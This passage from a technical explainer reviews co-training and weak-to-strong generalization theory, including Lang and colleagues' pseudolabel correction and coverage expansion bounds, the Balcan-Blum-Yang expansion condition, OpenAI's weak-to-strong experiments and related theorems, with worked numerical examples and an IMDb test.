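Lang and colleagues do not report final accuracies with and without data selection, so the evidence that selection helps is indirect. With T0, the cut statistic first selected pseudolabels that were 90% accurate on RTE and 89% accurate on CB, far above T0's overall test accuracy on either. After one round of training on CB, the selected half of DeBERTa's pseudolabels was 98% accurate. On TREC, selecting much less than half left one class with no pseudolabels, while selecting more made some classes' labels much less precise. With GPT-3, using confidence for the label model and the cut statistic for DeBERTa worked better than using the cut statistic for both, probably because distances between GPT-3's output probabilities do not reliably show which texts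 are similar.

TREC also shows two ways the models can improve. For five of the six classes, the label model's selected pseudolabels covered more examples each round while their precision stayed level or fell. This is *coverage expansion*, in which a student does well on examples its teacher left unlabeled. For the remaining class, precision rose as well. In one round, 39% of the label model's selected pseudolabels for this class were correct, but after training on them, DeBERTa selected pseudolabels that were 58% correct. This is *pseudolabel correction*, in which a student makes fewer errors than its teacher on examples the teacher labeled.

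Some of these results depend on more labeled data than the four examples. The researchers used 500 labeled TREC examples to choose the number of rounds and the share of data to select. For RTE and CB, they used a DeBERTa model already trained on MNLI, a large labeled data set for the same kind of question, while the fine-tuning baseline had not been trained on it. CB's test set has only 56 examples, so T0's 9-point gain there means five more correct answers.

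These models and results are from 2022, so the accuracies are weak evidence of how current language models would perform. *PEST*, a follow-up from the same year, replaced soft prompts with a more efficient fine-tuning method. This made it possible to co-train the 11-billion-parameter version of T0, and the results were better than the earlier ones for T0.

Sontag's group also used a one-way version of the method on medical text. Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors*, asked GPT-3 to expand ambiguous abbreviations in clinical notes, such as "PT", which can mean physical therapy or prothrombin time. They kept 75% of its answers with the cut statistic and trained PubMedBERT, a small biomedical model, on them. GPT-3 was right 86% of the time and the trained PubMedBERT 90%. PubMedBERT scored 78% on notes from another hospital's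 database, whose terms of use prohibited sending the text to GPT-3. An earlier model pretrained on millions of notes from that database scored 74%. A hospital could use this approach to benefit from a large external model without sending it any patient records.

### Expansion instead of independence

GPT-3 and DeBERTa take the same text as input, as do the rules and the student in the film-review example. Conditional independence therefore fails, so Blum and Mitchell's theorem does not explain why co-training the two models works.

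Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion* (2004), replaced independence with a much weaker condition. They considered only the positive examples and treated a model as either confident that an example is positive or undecided. Let *S*₁ be the set of descriptions in the first view about which the first model is confident, and *S*₂ the same for the second. The positive examples are ε-*expanding* if, for every choice of *S*₁ and *S*₂,

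P(exactly one model is confident) ≥ ε × min[P(both are confident), P(neither is confident)].

One model can teach the other using examples on which only it is confident. The condition guarantees that some such examples remain until the models have covered everything.

Suppose the positive examples fall into four clusters in each view, A1 to A4 and B1 to B4, and a model that learns the label of one example applies it to the whole cluster. Only eight combinations occur, all equally often: A1–B1, A1–B2, A2–B2, A2–B3, A3–B3, A3–B4, A4–B4 and A4–B1. These pairs are the links of a graph whose nodes are the clusters. At the start, the first model is confident only about A1. In each round, both models train on every example that at least one of them is confident about.

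| After round | First model confident about | Second model confident about | Both confident | Exactly one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A1 | none | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | A1 | B1, B2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | A1, A2, A4 | B1, B2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | A1, A2, A4 | all | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | all | all | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns count combinations. This graph is expanding with ε = 2/3, since in the worst case exactly one model is confident on two combinations, both are on three, and neither is on three. If A1 and A2 occurred only with B1 and B2, and A3 and A4 only with B3 and B4, the process would stop halfway. Under conditional independence, A1 would occur with all four B clusters, and the second model would learn everything in one round. Expansion thus explains why repeated rounds are useful.

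Heavily dependent views can still expand. In one of Balcan and colleagues' examples, the second view is a copy of the first except that one randomly chosen coordinate has a new random value. With *d* coordinates, ε is roughly proportional to 1/*d*.

They proved that co-training reaches any target error *e* in a number of rounds of order

(1/ε) × (log(1/*e*) + 1/ρ),

where ρ is the share of examples about which at least one model is confident at the start. While the models are jointly confident about less than they are jointly undecided about, each round multiplies the jointly confident share by at least 1 + ε/2.

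This theorem still assumes that each view is sufficient to determine the label, and it adds the strong assumption that the models are never confident and wrong. Neural networks don't guarantee this, but some simple learners do. If the positives fill a rectangle, for example, a learner can output the smallest rectangle around the positives it has seen, which never includes a negative.

Balcan and colleagues used an approximate calculation and simulations to examine what happens without this assumption, but did not prove a result. They built graphs with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view and let a small share of the links join clusters of opposite classes. Confidence spread quickly through the positive clusters, then crossed into the negative ones and spread there too. Overall accuracy rose for several rounds and then fell, so running co-training for longer can make the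 models worse.

The ICML paper has no new theorem. Lang and colleagues write that they take "implicit advantage" of earlier theory, including this result, and note that their two views are highly dependent. The 2004 theorem does not cover their method, because about 10% of the labels were wrong even in the good first selection on RTE. A guarantee for such models has to allow for confident mistakes. The 2024 theory by Lang and colleagues allows for them, uses a similar expansion condition, and does not require two views.

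## When a student can be more accurate than its teacher

In 2022, Lang and colleagues had left coverage expansion unexplained. Their 2024 paper tries to explain both it and pseudolabel correction.

Between the two papers, OpenAI researchers had drawn wide attention to the same effects in large language models. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones. They were interested in how people could supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for them to evaluate, and they used a weak model as a stand-in for the people. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

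(student − teacher) / (same strong model trained on true labels − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the strong model trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model of roughly GPT-2's level supplied the labels. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised the share recovered to nearly 80%. The results were much poorer for reward modeling, where a model learns to score a chatbot's answers.

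Lang and colleagues describe their paper as a step toward explaining these results, and an OpenAI "Superalignment Fast" grant paid for part of the work. In the OpenAI paper, Burns and colleagues call the teacher's errors "instance-dependent", meaning noise whose rate varies from example to example. Lang and colleagues doubt that even this kind of noise model suits a teacher whose errors are fixed.

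Earlier theory could not account for either effect. For a simple two-class task, Lang and colleagues show that a 2020 bound from the paper behind the FlyingSquid label model reduces to

student's error ≤ coverage × 4α(1 − α) + (1 − coverage),

where α is the teacher's error rate on covered examples. With 60% coverage and α = 0.2, this gives 0.78, which is worse than guessing. The second term counts every uncovered example as a mistake, and the first is more than three times what the teacher's own errors would contribute.

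A better bound must account for what the student can easily learn. Suppose a teacher labels film reviews by looking for the words "incredible" and "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy the teacher perfectly by putting all its weight on those two. But if the student starts from a representation of the whole text, it may be unable to copy the teacher's mistakes without also getting many similar reviews wrong.

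### Neighborhoods, robustness and expansion

The 2024 theory turns this idea into three definitions:

- The *neighborhood* of an example is a set of similar examples, such as its paraphrases. The relation is symmetric, so if one example is a neighbor of another, the reverse is also true.
- A student is *robust* at an example if it gives the example and all its neighbors the same label.
- Two sets of examples *A* and *B* satisfy *(c, q)-expansion* if every subset *U* that makes up more than a share *q* of *B* has enough neighbors in *A*:

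P(neighbors of *U* | *A*) ≥ *c* × P(*U* | *B*).

If *c* = 0.8 and *U* is half of *B*, the neighbors of *U* must make up at least 40% of *A*. The condition only has to hold for subsets that some possible student would produce, such as the examples it labels correctly and robustly.

The analysis treats each true label separately because the teacher may be much more accurate on one class than another. From here on, α is the share of covered examples with a given true label that the teacher mislabels, and it must be below one half.

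### How a student corrects pseudolabels

For pseudolabel correction, *B* is the set of examples with correct pseudolabels and *A* is the set with wrong ones. Suppose the teacher labels 800 of 1,000 negative reviews correctly and the other 200 wrongly, *c* is 0.8, and the student is robust everywhere.

1. The student is right on 720 of the 800 correctly labeled reviews, or 90%.
2. By expansion, at least 0.8 × 90% = 72% of the wrongly labeled reviews are neighbors of those 720. That is 144 reviews.
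3. The student gives each of the 144 the same label as its neighbor. That label is correct, so the student disagrees with the teacher on all of them.
4. The student can be wrong on at most the other 56, plus the 80 it missed in the first group. Its error rate is at most 13.6%, against the teacher's 20%.

The theorem states this in terms of the student's disagreement with the teacher, which is what training tries to reduce. Let *d* be this disagreement, *e* the student's true error, and *b* the share of wrongly labeled examples that the student gets right. With two classes, every disagreement on a correctly labeled example is a mistake, and every disagreement on a wrongly labeled one is a correction. It follows that

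*e* = *d* − α(2*b* − 1).

Expansion sets a minimum for *b*. The student must be right on the wrongly labeled examples at least *c* times as often as on the correctly labeled ones, which works out to *b* ≥ *c*′(1 − *e*), with *c*′ = *c*/(1 − α + *c*α). Substituting this into the equation and allowing for a share ρ of covered examples at which the student is not robust gives Theorem B.1:

*e* ≤ [*d* − α(2*c*′ − 1) + 2*c*′αρ] / (1 − 2*c*′α).

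In the example, *d* is 0.224, *c*′ is 0.833 and ρ is zero, so the bound is again 0.136. The theorem applies when the share of examples on which the student disagrees with the teacher or is not robust is at most 1 − *q* − α. This limit ensures that the group in step 1 is large enough to expand.

The conference version of the paper adds a proposition that the expansion condition fails if even one possible student can copy the teacher exactly on all covered examples. Such a student gives different labels to a wrongly labeled review and its correctly labeled neighbor, so it is not robust on the examples that step 2 relies on. A more flexible student may therefore have less expansion, but it may also have a lower *d*, which improves the bound, so the theory does not always favor larger or smaller students.

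### Uncovered examples and independent views

The argument for coverage expansion runs in the other direction, from uncovered examples to covered ones. If a robust student makes many mistakes on uncovered reviews, it must make the same mistakes on their covered neighbors. Many of those neighbors have correct pseudolabels, so the student disagrees with the teacher on them. A student that mostly agrees with the teacher on covered reviews therefore cannot be wrong on too many uncovered ones.

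Expansion toward correctly labeled examples is enough for a loose bound. The main theorem also requires the uncovered examples that the student gets right to have enough wrongly labeled neighbors. If both kinds of expansion hold with the same *c*, and the student is robust everywhere, its error on uncovered examples is at most

(*d* − *c*α) / (*c*(1 − 2α)),

or *q*, if that is larger.

Conditionally independent views are a special case. Return to the student that sees only X-rays while the rules read only the notes, and call two patients neighbors if they have the same image, whatever their notes contain. The student cannot tell neighbors apart, so it is robust everywhere. Under independence, any set of images is equally common among the patients whom the rules label correctly, label wrongly or leave unlabeled. This means that *c* = 1 and *q* = 0, and both bounds become

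(*d* − α) / (1 − 2α).

This matches the earlier formula for true error when the classes are balanced and the teacher is equally accurate on both, so the new theorems include Blum and Mitchell's setting.

### Robustness on average

In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020), Wei, Shen and colleagues had already used expansion to explain how a student can correct wrong pseudolabels without a second view. In their version, every small enough subset of a class must have a neighborhood at least *c* times its size, and neighbors must rarely belong to different classes. Here *c* is a growth factor greater than 1, so its values can't be compared with those given earlier. Their training objective penalizes the student at any example where it gives even one neighbor a different label.

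The theorem, as Lang and colleagues restate it, requires *c* > 3 and a teacher that is wrong on less than a third of each class. If neighbors always belong to the same class, the student's error is then at most 2/(*c* − 1) times the teacher's, or half of it when *c* = 5. Applying this result to rules means counting uncovered examples as teacher errors, so the rules must cover more than two thirds of the data, and many sets of rules cover far less.

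Requiring all neighbors to get the same label is also unrealistic for ordinary neural networks, because a small change to an input can often change the label they give it. Lang and colleagues relax this requirement by letting the student label up to a share η of an example's neighbors differently from the example. If the student gives different labels to an example and a random neighbor 2% of the time on average, and η is 10%, then at most 2%/10% = 20% of examples fail the relaxed condition.

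In return, the data must satisfy *robust expansion*. A set's neighborhood must stay large even without links that carry up to a share η of the total weight. Links between common examples weigh more. This condition excludes sets that have many neighbors only through a few rare links.

### A test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on the IMDb reviews. Their teacher compares how often "incredible" and "horrible" appear and abstains when the counts are equal, so it covers only 6% of reviews. The student is a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns text into a representation.

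The student averaged 81.8% accuracy on the test set over five runs, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on all the true labels. The student correctly labeled 85.8% of the uncovered negative reviews and 74.9% of the uncovered positive ones. A word-counting student copied the teacher's labels on covered reviews and labeled every uncovered review negative, for an overall accuracy of 50.1%.

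To measure expansion, the researchers needed neighbors with different pseudolabels. These are hard to find in an ordinary data set, so the researchers created them by paraphrasing. For instance, they changed "an incredible burden" in a complaint to "a burden", and GPT-4 then rewrote it with "a horrible burden". The meaning stays the same, but the pseudolabel changes from wrong to correct. The researchers used a classifier trained on true labels to check that the paraphrases kept their sentiment.

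For each trained student, they compared its accuracy on these rewritten reviews with its accuracy on real reviews that had correct pseudolabels. The ratio is an estimate of *c* for that student, and they used the lowest of the five estimates. The table gives the results for covered reviews, with the largest disagreement and error from the five runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
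| Expansion, *c* | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Teacher's error, α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Disagreement, *d* | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's actual error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

For negative reviews, *c*′ is 0.862 and the bound is (0.12 − 0.11 × 0.725)/(1 − 0.190) = 0.050. This is well below the teacher's error, which suggests that the student should correct pseudolabels, and it did. For positive reviews, *c*′ is 0.596 and the bound is 0.374, which is above the teacher's error, and the student's worst run was slightly worse than the teacher.

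These calculations set ρ to zero. The researchers explain in the paper's appendix that they ignored the term for non-robust examples to focus on expansion. The figures therefore apply to a perfectly robust student and are not guaranteed limits for the students they trained. This may not matter much for negative reviews, because each 10% of non-robust examples adds only 2.3 points to the bound, which stays below the teacher's error until about 26% of examples are non-robust. For positive reviews, each 10% adds 6.5 points.

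The bounds for uncovered reviews are looser, at 0.37 for negative reviews and 0.33 for positive ones, while the student's largest errors were 0.16 and 0.29. The bound for negative reviews is also fragile because their expansion toward correctly labeled examples was only 0.16. At that level, the theorem's conditions fail if the student is non-robust on more than about 2% of the uncovered negative reviews.

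The contrast between the two classes is also less sharp than it appears in the table. On average, the student was right on 69.1% of covered positive reviews and the teacher on 67.1%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. The student can improve on the teacher even when the upper bound on the student's error is above the teacher's error.

The estimates of *c* may be too high, because the true value is the minimum over all possible students and five training runs may easily miss the worst one. The paper proves that expansion can be estimated reliably from enough data, with an error that shrinks roughly as √(*V*/*n*), where *V* is the VC dimension and *n* the number of examples in *A*. But a set of 25,000 IMDb reviews contains only about 110 negative ones with wrong pseudolabels, and this student's VC dimension is 769, so the error bound is too large to be useful here. The first version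 of the paper claimed to prove that expansion can be checked from finite data. One passage in the conference version claims only to outline a framework for checking it, though the abstract keeps the stronger wording.

All of this evidence comes from one data set and one very simple teacher. It makes expansion a plausible explanation for why students trained on keyword rules can be more accurate than the rules, but it does not show that expansion also explains OpenAI's results with GPT-4.

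### Other explanations

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the student's advantage without using neighborhoods. Their theorem concerns models that predict numbers, with squared differences as the measure of error. It assumes that the average of any two possible students is also a possible student, and that one possible student is exactly right. Training picks the possible student closest to the teacher, and geometry then gives

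student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between them.

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. *On the Emergence of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives a related result without the assumption about averages.

This formula and Theorem B.1 are compatible, even though disagreement with the teacher is good in the formula and bad in the theorem. Charikar and colleagues consider a student that already fits the teacher as closely as it can, so the remaining disagreement reflects teacher errors that the student cannot imitate. In Theorem B.1, *c* and α are fixed, and extra disagreement may mean extra mistakes by the student.

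According to the first theory, we can measure how much the student has gained from its disagreement with the teacher alone. According to the second, we also need to know whether wrongly labeled examples have enough correctly labeled neighbors. The results on positive IMDb reviews fit the second theory better, since the student disagreed with the teacher on up to 29% of those reviews and gained little. These results don't refute the first theory, because its theorem is about squared error and assumes that the student can represent the right answer.

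Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study students with far more parameters than training examples. In their idealized model, the student fits every training pseudolabel exactly, including the wrong ones, and can still be accurate on new examples even if the teacher barely beats guessing. Under other settings, the student does no better than guessing. These results are consistent with the proposition about students that copy their teachers, because that proposition concerns copying on all covered examples, including ones the student has never seen. A student that matches every training label may still disagree with its teacher on new data, so one should measure disagreement on examples held out from training.

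*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) argues that the usual procedure, plain fine-tuning on a weak teacher's labels, has fundamental limits.

The expansion theory offers no guarantee when a teacher makes systematic errors that the student can easily learn, because expansion fails if the student can fit those errors without making others. Burns and colleagues raise a similar concern about their experiments. Today's strong models may not have learned features that help them imitate a weaker model's mistakes, but future models will probably represent human behavior very well. Copying a human supervisor's errors could then be much easier than copying a small language model's.
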